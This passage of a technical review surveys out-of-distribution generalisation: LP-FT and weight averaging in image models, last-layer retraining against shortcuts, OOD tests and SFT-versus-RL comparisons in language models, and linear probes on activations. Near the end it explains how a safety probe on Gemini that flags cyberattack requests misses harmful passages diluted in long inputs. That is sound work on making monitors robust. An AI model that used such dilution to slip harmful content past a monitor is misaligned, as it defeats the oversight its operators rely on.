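The analysis suggests training the head on frozen features before fine-tuning the whole network, a method Kumar and colleagues call LP-FT. They compared it with ordinary fine-tuning and a source-trained probe on ten shifts, using backbones pretrained by contrastive methods, including CLIP. They chose hyperparameters using only ID data. Averaged over the six training datasets, ID accuracy was 85.1% for fine-tuning, 82.9% for the probe and 85.7% for LP-FT. The table gives OOD accuracy in per cent.

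| Shift | Fine-tuning | Probe | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to STL-10 | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
| Entity-30, new subtypes of each class | 60.7 | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| Living-17, new subtypes of each animal | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| DomainNet, sketches to other styles | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| FMoW, North America to Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
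| ImageNet to four other test sets, average | 48.1 | 58.1 | 60.6 |
| All ten shifts, average | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |

On average, fine-tuning was about 2 points more accurate than the probe on ID data and 7 points less accurate on OOD data. Its OOD accuracy was higher only on the two reproduced test sets, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2. Without DomainNet, the probe's average OOD lead falls to about 5 points. Fine-tuning was also less accurate on DomainNet's ID data, so the result there is not a trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy.

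Even when stopped at the point with the best OOD accuracy, fine-tuning was less accurate on OOD data than the linear probe (61.3% against 67.1%), as the theory predicts. Kumar and colleagues also measured how far fine-tuning moved the feature vectors of Living-17 images. The average distance was 0.0188 for ID images and 0.0167 for OOD images. The larger ID distance fits the theory, but in the linear model features in unseen directions would not move at all, so real networks match the theory only loosely. With LP-FT, the distances were about 0.001 for both, which is stronger evidence that a good starting head protects the features.

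Later tests have found smaller benefits. In Teterwak and colleagues' comparison, LP-FT beat ordinary fine-tuning by 0.8 points on the full data. On the unaligned images, it gained 6.6 points on Terra Incognita, the wildlife-camera dataset, and lost 5.7 on VLCS, a collection of ordinary photographs. Those networks trained on several domains at once, which may leave fewer directions unseen than Kumar and colleagues' single training sets. This could explain the smaller benefits, but nobody tested it.

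The probe's advantage over fine-tuning also depends heavily on the pretraining. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared the two in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*. On Office-Home, a dataset of everyday objects in four styles, the probe scored 67.9% against fine-tuning's 65.5% with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet labels, but 43.4% against 57.3% with one pretrained by the contrastive method MoCo-v2. On PACS, even with label pretraining, the probe matched fine-tuning on photographs (97.7% against 97.4%) but fell far behind on sketches (45.9% against 77.1%). The probe tended to do better the closer the test images were to ImageNet. Yu and colleagues regard its wins as a sign that pretraining had leaked information about the test domain, and recommend self-supervised weights for comparing methods. The leak helps a developer who wants an accurate classifier, but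 a method's score on such a benchmark may not carry over to images unlike those in pretraining.

### Averaging pretrained and fine-tuned weights

Another way to keep useful parts of the pretrained network is to fine-tune it and then move its weights part of the way back:

θ = (1 − α)·θ_pretrained + α·θ_fine-tuned, with α between 0 and 1.

The two-feature classifier shows why a mixture can be more accurate than both the pretrained and fine-tuned classifiers. If the pretrained classifier uses only x₁ (a = 0) and fine-tuning raises a to 1, the mixture halfway between them has a = 0.5. On training data, the mixture is about one point less accurate than the fine-tuned classifier. If x₂ has half its strength in deployment, the mixture scores 86.8%, compared with 84.1% for the pretrained classifier and 85.6% for the fine-tuned one. If x₂ reverses, its accuracy falls between theirs.

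Averaging weights is the same as averaging outputs in a linear model, but this is not guaranteed in a deep network, so the evidence has to come from experiments. CLIPood, which averages CLIP's original weights with the fine-tuned ones, scored best overall in the comparison by Teterwak and colleagues. It also trains with a loss based on CLIP's text features, and the comparison does not separate the two effects. MPA is a cleaner test of averaging in general, because all it does is average the weights that fine-tuning passes through after an initial period. It beat ERM by 8.1 points on the full data and by 6.0 on the unaligned images. SWAD, which chooses the weights to average by their loss on source data, scored about 2 points below MPA on the unaligned images. Teterwak and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the source domains.

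### Which shifts pretraining can fix

All these methods assume that the pretrained network contains something worth keeping. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) argue in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* that pretraining helps a model extrapolate to inputs unlike its training data but does not correct biases in those data.

Their argument uses logistic regression on training inputs that all lie in a subspace W. As in the two-layer model, the gradient is a combination of training inputs, so gradient descent never changes the part of the weight vector perpendicular to W. Inside W, the loss has a single minimum, which training reaches from any starting point. The final weights are therefore

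ŵ = w*_train + (the part of w_initial perpendicular to W),

where w*_train depends only on the training data. Pretraining can affect the prediction only for inputs that lie partly outside W. If the shift stays inside W, for example because a correlation between background and label reverses, the pretrained model ends up exactly where any other model does. Deep networks are not so simple, and the head in Kumar and colleagues' model can spoil the perpendicular part as well.

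Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested whether pretraining helps on four altered versions of ImageNet. Two of the shifts introduced no new kinds of input. In one, a coloured tint predicted the label during training but not afterwards, and in the other the class proportions changed. The remaining two introduced a random tint absent from training and upside-down images. They fine-tuned two pretrained vision transformers and measured effective robustness, which is accuracy on shifted data beyond what a baseline line predicts from accuracy on unshifted data. It was close to zero for the first two shifts and substantial for the others. They fitted the line to checkpoints of a single model trained from scratch, a weaker baseline than many independent models would give.

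Natural shifts mix both kinds, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell ImageNet images from shifted ones. They used it to split each shifted dataset into familiar images, which could have come from ImageNet, and unfamiliar images, which could not. Across 55 pretrained models fine-tuned on ImageNet, effective robustness was much higher on the unfamiliar images for both sketches and artistic renditions. On ImageNet-V2 it was low for both groups and never above 1.8 points overall, even for a model with a billion parameters. The researchers suggest that ImageNet-V2 images are harder rather than unfamiliar. Fine-tuning may also have removed some robustness, since CLIP models without ImageNet training lose unusually little accuracy on ImageNet-V2.

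### Retraining the last layer

A new head might stop a network from relying on a shortcut in its training data, but a better backbone will not. In last-layer retraining, also known as deep feature reweighting, a developer trains a network with ERM, freezes the backbone and fits a new head on a small balanced dataset in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. In the two-feature example, a balanced set has equal numbers of examples with each sign of x₂. The best head for that set ignores x₂ and has 84.1% accuracy in both groups.

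The method needs no group labels for the large training set, but building the balanced set requires knowing the shortcut. It also can't recover features that the backbone never learned. Chew and Wang describe a further limit in convolutional networks, which usually average each feature over all image positions before the head, mixing signals from the object and the background.

Researchers measured the mixing on images made of a small photograph joined to a handwritten digit. The label depends on the photograph, but in training the digit usually predicts it too. They swapped one half of an image for the same half of another image and recorded how much the output changed. The photograph's share of the change was 95.6% in a network trained on data where the digit was uninformative, 69.9% after ERM and 81.6% after last-layer retraining. Last-layer retraining therefore reduced the digit's influence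 but did not eliminate it.

A head can sometimes separate mixed features by combining them, so Chew and Wang overstate the limit when they explain that it has to keep or drop each one as a whole. For example, if one feature is photograph plus digit and another is photograph minus digit, their sum contains only the photograph. The limit applies when no such combination exists, or when the balanced set is too small for the head to learn it.

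Deep attention reweighting replaces the plain average with a learned one that gives some positions in the image more weight, and trains it together with the head on the balanced set. The photograph's share rose to 95.2%. The table shows percentage accuracy on the minority groups for networks trained from random weights.

| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining | With learned averaging |
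|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph and digit | 67.5 | 78.9 | 75.6 | 79.0 |
| Spawrious (generated images) | 89.2 | 95.0 | 94.6 | 98.6 |
| Waterbirds | 67.4 | 76.7 | 73.3 | 74.6 |
| Spuco (animals) | 39.8 | 65.3 | 63.2 | 67.1 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 90.8 | 95.0 | 96.2 | 97.4 |
| UrbanCars | 73.0 | 82.2 | 87.1 | 89.7 |

Last-layer retraining did about as well as group DRO on average (81.7% against 82.2%) and needed much less labelling. Learned averaging added 1.2 to 4.0 points, but it did not help on coloured digits, because shape and colour occupy the same pixels and cannot be separated by position.

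### Combining pretraining with balanced data

If pretraining helps with unfamiliar inputs and balanced data help with shortcuts, a developer facing both problems should use both. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried this on the FMoW satellite images, which pose both problems. They fine-tuned a CLIP network, retrained its last layer on data balanced across regions, and measured accuracy in the worst region. Each step gave some effective robustness over networks trained from scratch, and the two together gave more. The two steps mostly corrected errors on different images, which supports the view that they solve different problems.

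They also tested how few balanced examples a pretrained network needs. In the CelebA portraits, 24% of the women but 2% of the men are blond, so a hair-colour classifier can use gender as a shortcut. They took photographs of women and used an image editor to change only the hair, producing pairs of images with opposite labels that were otherwise nearly identical. A CLIP network fine-tuned on just 64 of these images was accurate and had high effective robustness in the worst group, although it had seen no men in fine-tuning. The same network fine-tuned on all of CelebA had very little effective robustness. Networks trained from scratch on the edited images were also robust, but needed many more of them to reach a similar accuracy.

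Hair colour is unusually easy to edit. A developer trying to fix a chest X-ray model that has learned to recognise the hospital would need pairs of images that differ in disease but not in scanner, and no simple edit produces them. Collecting equal numbers of sick and healthy patients from each hospital is more realistic, though Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that balancing groups this way worked less well than editing on CelebA.

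## Do these findings hold for language models?

The image results carry over only partly to language models. Models that improve on the training task often improve on mildly shifted tests too, and shortcuts cause failures similar to those in image models, but researchers have run far fewer controlled comparisons on text than on images. They also disagree about which data are out of distribution (OOD) for a model trained on much of the web. Nearly all the models below are small or several years old, and far less capable than the strongest current systems.

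### What counts as out of distribution

An ImageNet classifier has a fixed, known training set. A language model is first trained to predict the next word in text from a large part of the public web, which may include the test questions, the documents they were based on or posts that discuss the answers. A test can therefore differ from the fine-tuning data but overlap with the pretraining data.

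It is hard to check whether a language model saw test data during pretraining, even when the pretraining data are public. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* examines two families of models, OPT and OLMo2, and OLMo2's training data are public. The researchers tried two methods of detecting test data in pretraining. Most of the results were inconclusive, and they suggested only that the models had not memorised the test sets outright. A direct search would have needed an enormous index of the training text.

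Most researchers therefore define OOD relative to the data they used for fine-tuning. The table lists common definitions.

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Source of the data | Fine-tune on questions about encyclopedia articles, test on questions about news |
| Difficulty | Fine-tune on ordinary maths problems, test on competition problems |
| Rules | Fine-tune on a card game, test with new values for some cards |
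| Task | Fine-tune on maths, test on logic puzzles |
| Date | Test on problems published after the model's training ended |
| Model under study | Train a predictor on one model's outputs, apply it to another's |

Of these changes, only a later date rules out copies of the test in the pretraining data, and even then a new problem may closely resemble an old one. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) includes problems from 2026 competitions among its ordinary maths tests and uses "out-of-distribution" only for eight logical, spatial and algorithmic tasks. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) separates new topics from new tasks. One of its new tasks is MMLU, 14,042 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, which can show whether fine-tuning on opinion surveys damaged the model's general knowledge.

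The distinction between a label-preserving shift and a new-task shift is less sharp for language models. An image classifier needs a new head for new labels, but a language model's head scores every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, so the same head can attempt any task that a user can put into words. Researchers can therefore measure accuracy on a new task without fitting a probe.

Under mild shifts, the results resemble accuracy on the line. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) uses Bayesian optimisation to fine-tune language models on maths, then tests them on harder competition problems. With Qwen2.5-7B, the method led on problems of the type used in training and on all four competition sets. With Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, it made a difference of less than a point on the training type, and usually on the competition problems too. One competition set has only 30 problems,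 so the choice of random seed can change a gap by several points.

Results can differ sharply within one study depending on how "out-of-distribution" is defined. *Divergent Paths* (2026) trains a network to predict whether an AI agent will succeed from the record of its steps. When the agents ran on an unseen language model, the network's average AUROC was 0.795 after training on records from one other model and 0.835 after training on two, compared with about 0.86 when the training data included that model. On unseen benchmarks, the trained network did no better than an untrained one, however many benchmarks the training data covered.

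### One task, seven test sets

*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* examines whether a model that does well on one OOD test set also does well on others. The task is natural language inference, which means judging whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers fine-tuned OPT models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters and OLMo2 models with 7 to 32 billion on up to 128 examples from either the SNLI or MNLI dataset. They then tested each model on the other dataset and on six more, including HANS, which is designed to expose reliance on superficial cues, and ANLI, which contains examples chosen because earlier models got them wrong.

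The table gives the accuracy of the largest model in each family after fine-tuning on 128 SNLI examples, averaged over three runs. Guessing would score 50%.

| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (training dataset) | 96.1 | 98.0 |
| MNLI | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| SciTail | 76.8 | 60.7 |
| RTE | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| HANS | 58.8 | 66.7 |
| ANLI | 53.0 | 65.4 |
| WNLI | 52.0 | 73.9 |
| PAWS | 49.7 | 69.6 |

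OPT and OLMo2 differ by 2 points on SNLI, but OLMo2 leads by 20 points on PAWS and trails by 16 on SciTail. A developer who tested only on PAWS would therefore choose a different model from one who tested only on SciTail.

Better models tend to score higher everywhere, which would make the test sets look related even if they measured different abilities. The researchers therefore removed the effect of in-domain accuracy, meaning accuracy on the fine-tuning dataset. They saved checkpoints during fine-tuning and, for each OOD test set d, fitted a smooth curve f_d that predicts accuracy on d from in-domain accuracy s. The residual at checkpoint t is

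e_d(t) = (accuracy on d at t) − f_d(s(t)).

This is similar to effective robustness, except that the curve runs through checkpoints of one model instead of many models. The correlation between the residuals of two test sets, called a partial correlation, shows whether a checkpoint that does unexpectedly well on one also does so on the other.

One study found no consistent pattern in the partial correlations between test sets. The same pair could have a positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another. The correlations did not get stronger in larger models, and neither fine-tuning dataset made them more regular.

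Noise may explain part of this. OLMo2 32B fine-tuned on MNLI averaged 81.8% on SNLI over three runs, with a standard deviation of 24.8 points. Successive checkpoints of a run are also not independent. With so few runs, a correlation between residuals could change sign by chance. The accuracies support using several test sets more strongly than the partial correlations do.

The fine-tuning method also avoids the randomly initialised head that distorted features in Kumar and colleagues' image models, because the researchers phrased each example so that the pretrained model's next-word scores gave the answer. They cite earlier language-model studies in which this kind of fine-tuning gave strong OOD results. OPT dates from 2022 and OLMo2 from 2024. The researchers lacked the computing resources to test larger models.

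### Shortcuts in question answering

A model can score well on OOD data and still rely on shortcuts. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared ten question-answering models from the BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA, DeBERTa and T5 families, which are older and much smaller than current chat models. All ten were trained on SQuAD, a dataset in which the answer to each question is a phrase in an accompanying passage.

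Earlier work identified several shortcuts that question-answering models use. For example, a model may pick a phrase near words from the question, or the first name in the passage when the question begins with "Who". To measure reliance on a shortcut, Štefánik and colleagues split the SQuAD validation questions into those the shortcut answers correctly and those it does not, and computed the relative drop in accuracy from the first group to the second. If accuracy is 90% where the shortcut works and 81% where it fails, the drop is 10%.

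They ranked the models by average drop over five shortcuts and by accuracy on each test set, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair of models the same way and −1 if they disagree on every pair. The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment, in which they trained a RoBERTa-Large model on each dataset and measured its average drop.

| Dataset | τ with the shortcut ranking | Drop after training on this dataset |
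|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD (in-distribution) | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

A τ of 0.09 means that the two rankings agree on about 55% of pairs, barely better than chance. T5-Large had the highest accuracy on both NewsQA and NaturalQuestions, but its average drop was 4.65%. ELECTRA-Large, which tied for the highest SQuAD accuracy, had an average drop of 3.61%. Choosing by in-distribution accuracy would have worked better in this case.

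The comparison favours SQuAD because Štefánik and colleagues measured the shortcuts on SQuAD's own validation questions, so a model that fails where shortcuts fail also loses accuracy on SQuAD as a whole. Some rankings also depend on small differences. For example, T5-Large beat ELECTRA-Large on NewsQA by only 0.6 points.

Štefánik and colleagues attribute part of the problem to shortcuts that the datasets share. Models trained on TriviaQA or SearchQA relied on the tested shortcuts about five times as much as the model trained on SQuAD. Relying on a shared shortcut can raise both the in-distribution and the OOD score, as Salaudeen and colleagues warned about image benchmarks. A dataset that trains poor models can still be a good test, as TriviaQA shows. Štefánik and colleagues found no clear reason why some test sets are less informative than others, but noticed that the two least informative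 have unusual formats, with markers between sections or references inside the passage. Those tests may partly measure how well a model handles the format.

### Holding out tasks and whole categories

Removing entire tasks from the training data is a stricter test. *StrategyBench* (2026) is a collection of reasoning tasks taken mainly from BIG-Bench, a large public benchmark. *Cognitively Decoupled Meta-Induction for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes versions of StrategyBench that hold out subtasks, tasks or broad categories.

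To measure how far each version is from the training tasks, the study fitted a small network to predict Qwen3-4B's accuracy on each training task, then applied the network to the held-out tasks.

| Held out from training | R² of the prediction | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| Only individual questions | 0.91 | 3.1 points |
| 28 subtasks | 0.68 | 6.2 points |
| 19 tasks | 0.38 | 9.4 points |
| 7 categories | 0.15 | 12.8 points |

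For this model, accuracy on familiar tasks predicts accuracy well on new questions of the same kind but very poorly on a new category. R² measures only how predictable the accuracies are, so a model with a low R² can still be accurate, although Wang and colleagues describe a low R² as a sign of a capability gap.

The researchers trained three small models to write a general strategy from a few solved examples. Another copy of the model then applied the strategy to a question the first copy had not seen. Reinforcement learning rewarded strategies that led to correct answers. The table compares accuracy before training, using ordinary prompting with solved examples, to accuracy after training, using the strategy method. It also includes two commercial models that the researchers did not train.

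| Model | Training tasks, before | Training tasks, after | Held-out tasks, before | Held-out tasks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 29.3 | 64.7 | 53.3 | 63.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 26.0 | 43.0 | 45.0 | 55.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.0 | 23.0 | 44.3 | 48.3 |
| Gemini-3-flash | 84.7 | – | 84.0 | – |
| GPT-5 | 80.3 | – | 73.7 | – |

Before training, all three small models scored much higher on the held-out tasks than on the training tasks, so the held-out tasks were easier for them. Training raised Qwen3-4B's score by 35.3 points on the training tasks and 9.7 on the held-out ones, so a little over a quarter of the gain carried over. Its two scores after training differ by less than 2 points, which on their own would wrongly suggest near-perfect generalisation. Comparing each score with the same model's score before training avoids this mistake.

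Another method trained Qwen3-4B across tasks without explicit strategies. Accuracy rose from 29.3% to 32.0% on the training tasks but fell from 53.3% to 28.7% on the held-out tasks. Accuracy on a separate maths test also fell, from 63.1% to 16.8%, so the training probably damaged the model in general, although the first two results resemble the inverse relation seen in some image models.

Wang and colleagues describe the held-out set behind these scores as tasks in one place and as the 28 subtasks in another, and these two kinds of split differ a lot in how predictable they are. All the tasks come from a public benchmark that may have been in the models' pretraining data. GPT-5 scored 51 points higher than untrained Qwen3-4B on the training tasks, and newer models have since overtaken GPT-5, so these results provide little evidence about how the best current systems respond to training.

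### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Developers adapt pretrained language models in two main ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on a question x with a reference answer y* and minimises −log p(y* | x). Reinforcement learning (RL) trains the model on answers y that it generates itself and maximises the expected reward E[r(x, y)], where r often comes from an automatic check of the final answer.

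Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that accepts text and images. In one task, the model had to combine the values of four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other task, the model followed directions through city streets, answering with compass directions in training and with words such as "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule. Chu and colleagues also changed the images, training on black cards and testing on red ones, and training on routes in New York and testing on other cities.

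Both methods started from the same model, which had already received some SFT, and used the same amount of computation. The table gives success rates in per cent, except in the navigation rows with a new rule, which give the share of correct steps.

| Shifted test | Start | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new rule | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards as images, new rule | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
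| Navigation as text, new rule | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation with images, new rule | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Cards as images, new colour | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| Navigation with images, new cities | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

RL improved every score and SFT lowered every score, but by varying amounts. Under the new card rule, RL added only 3 to 4 points, and the model still failed at least 85% of the time. The three figures for new cities are all multiples of 1/18, which would fit a test of only 18 routes. In that case, the model got just one fewer route right after SFT.

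RL also depended on SFT. When Chu and colleagues applied RL to the text version of the card game without SFT beforehand, every run failed because the model's answers were too rambling for the reward to guide training. When they started from a model that had received too much SFT, RL could not restore its performance under the new rule.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the collapse with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They suspected that SFT had taught the models to ignore instructions that never varied. To test this, they gave the models new instructions, such as "1 means up", but scored the answers by the old rule. Except for Qwen2.5-7B on the card game, success under this scoring closely followed ordinary in-distribution success, so the models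 still knew how to solve the puzzles but answered by the old rule.

Lin and colleagues addressed this by varying the instructions, replacing the four action names in each Sokoban training example with random words and stating the mapping in the prompt. Performance on unseen instructions rose sharply, while performance on the original task changed little. Invariant risk minimisation depends on varied training environments too. Varied instructions also make the test data less different from the training data, because a model trained on many mappings has learned to apply a new one.

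Harder puzzles, with larger grids or more boxes, needed a second change. Training on the correct move alone did not generalise well to them, but training on worked reasoning did. With both changes, SFT matched or beat RL on these tasks. Lin and colleagues took the worked reasoning from a Qwen3-8B model they had first trained with RL, so the comparison does not show that developers can do without RL.

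The dispute continued with more realistic tasks. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems and tested it on twelve other reasoning tasks, such as science questions and planning. RL raised its average score on these tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem did worse than RL, whether the solutions came from the stronger Qwen3-14B or from the RL-trained model.

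But RL had used eight attempts per problem, and SFT only one. Hou and colleagues removed this difference in stages. When SFT used about 39,000 correct solutions, matching the number RL had produced, it came close to RL. Adding about 98,000 incorrect attempts made it roughly equal to RL. They suggest that wrong solutions help because many of their steps are right. The best SFT model, trained on a mixture of 90% solutions from the RL-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B, scored higher than RL. As in Lin and colleagues' experiment, RL came first and SFT then learned to imitate its outputs.

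Averages over such tasks can also hide formatting failures. On MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten options, guessing would score about 10%. Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.2% before training, 45.7% after RL and 1.1% after SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions. The SFT score is so far below chance that it suggests the model often gave answers in a form the scoring program did not recognise. RL's apparent advantage in reasoning may therefore come partly from stating answers clearly.

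*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) adds that the original comparisons differ in several conditions. Chu and colleagues trained without long worked reasoning, while others stopped training early or began from models that had already learned to follow instructions. Some studies also measure whether fine-tuning damages old abilities rather than whether it creates new ones. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) agrees that RL generalises better in models that handle images and text, but attributes the gap to the training data and describes an attempt to close it by filtering the SFT examples.

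The later experiments make it unlikely that the SFT objective alone causes the collapse that Chu and colleagues saw. It is still unclear whether SFT can match RL without examples from an RL-trained model. Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and the Llama models are small open models from 2024 and 2025, and none of these experiments compares the two methods on a leading commercial model.

### Probes trained on one kind of text

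Researchers also fit linear probes to a language model's activations, the feature vectors that its layers compute for each word. Many want a detector, for example of false statements, that works on text unlike its training examples, so they train the probe on one kind of text and apply it unchanged to another, as with the source-trained probes described earlier.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a generalisation failure in probes for truthfulness. Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on activations to predict whether a statement is true, and Levinstein and Herrmann later showed that such probes fail on simple changes such as negation. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both associate Paris with France, so a probe that detects familiar associations would do well on plain statements and fail on negated ones. The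 study therefore gives more weight to a probe's performance on new kinds of text than to its in-distribution score.

*Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) describes a similar failure. Its probes use Qwen models, including versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to estimate a writer's proficiency in a foreign language. Their performance dropped by 37.9% on texts from a different collection of learners' writing. According to the study, the probes had learned the language and topic of a text, which correlate with the grades in the training collection. Collections may also differ in their grading standards, which would be concept shift.

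Probes for grammatical correctness, by contrast, generalise fairly well. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) tests probes across datasets and across grammatical phenomena. Leaving out the tests within a single phenomenon lowered the share of successful probes by only 4.1% when the probes read the activations at the critical region of the sentence, and by 2.2% when they read them at the end. The probes were still more accurate within the phenomenon they had learned from, by 14.0% at the critical region and 6.6% at the end. They generalised especially well in larger models. One possible reason is that grammar helps a model predict the next word in every kind of text, whereas a language grade depends on the people who assigned it.

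A difference in length alone between training and deployment inputs can harm performance. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, studied probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones. The simplest probe gives each word a score and averages the scores, so a long text can dilute the effect of a harmful passage. Suppose ten words each score +5 and all the others score −1. The average is +0.2 in a text of 50 words but −0.94 in a text of 1,000 words, so the probe no longer flags the same passage. Kramár and colleagues improved results on long inputs by using the highest scores instead of an average, but broad generalisation also required training on varied data. Training directly on long inputs would have cost more than ten times as much.

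How a model works on a question can change what a linear probe finds. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) fits probes that predict whether a model will answer correctly, using activations from before the answer begins. When GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, reasoned at length, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.64 and a small non-linear network reached 0.76. Without extended reasoning, the non-linear network added little or nothing. The study suggests that after long reasoning the activations still contain information about whether the answer will be correct, but no longer in a form a linear probe can read.

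### Which layers to probe

Studies of language models differ in how they choose which layer to probe, and few compare these choices under distribution shift. Kramár and colleagues use one layer from the middle of the network. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* fits a probe at every layer and at several word positions. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* picks the layer with the best cross-validated AUROC. If the cross-validation texts all come from one source, that rule has the same weakness as choosing a model by in-distribution accuracy.

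In the study of learners' writing, which fitted probes at every fifth layer, the model whose probes did best on a new collection kept changing from layer to layer, so the results could not establish which model represents proficiency best. The 8-billion-parameter model seemed worse than the 4-billion one on the average over all layers, but only because one type of probe did unusually badly. Without that probe, the larger model was ahead by 0.002. In vision models, intermediate layers often carry over to new data better than the last ones, but these studies do not establish that this holds for language models. A developer who needs a probe for new text has to compare layers on labelled examples of that text.
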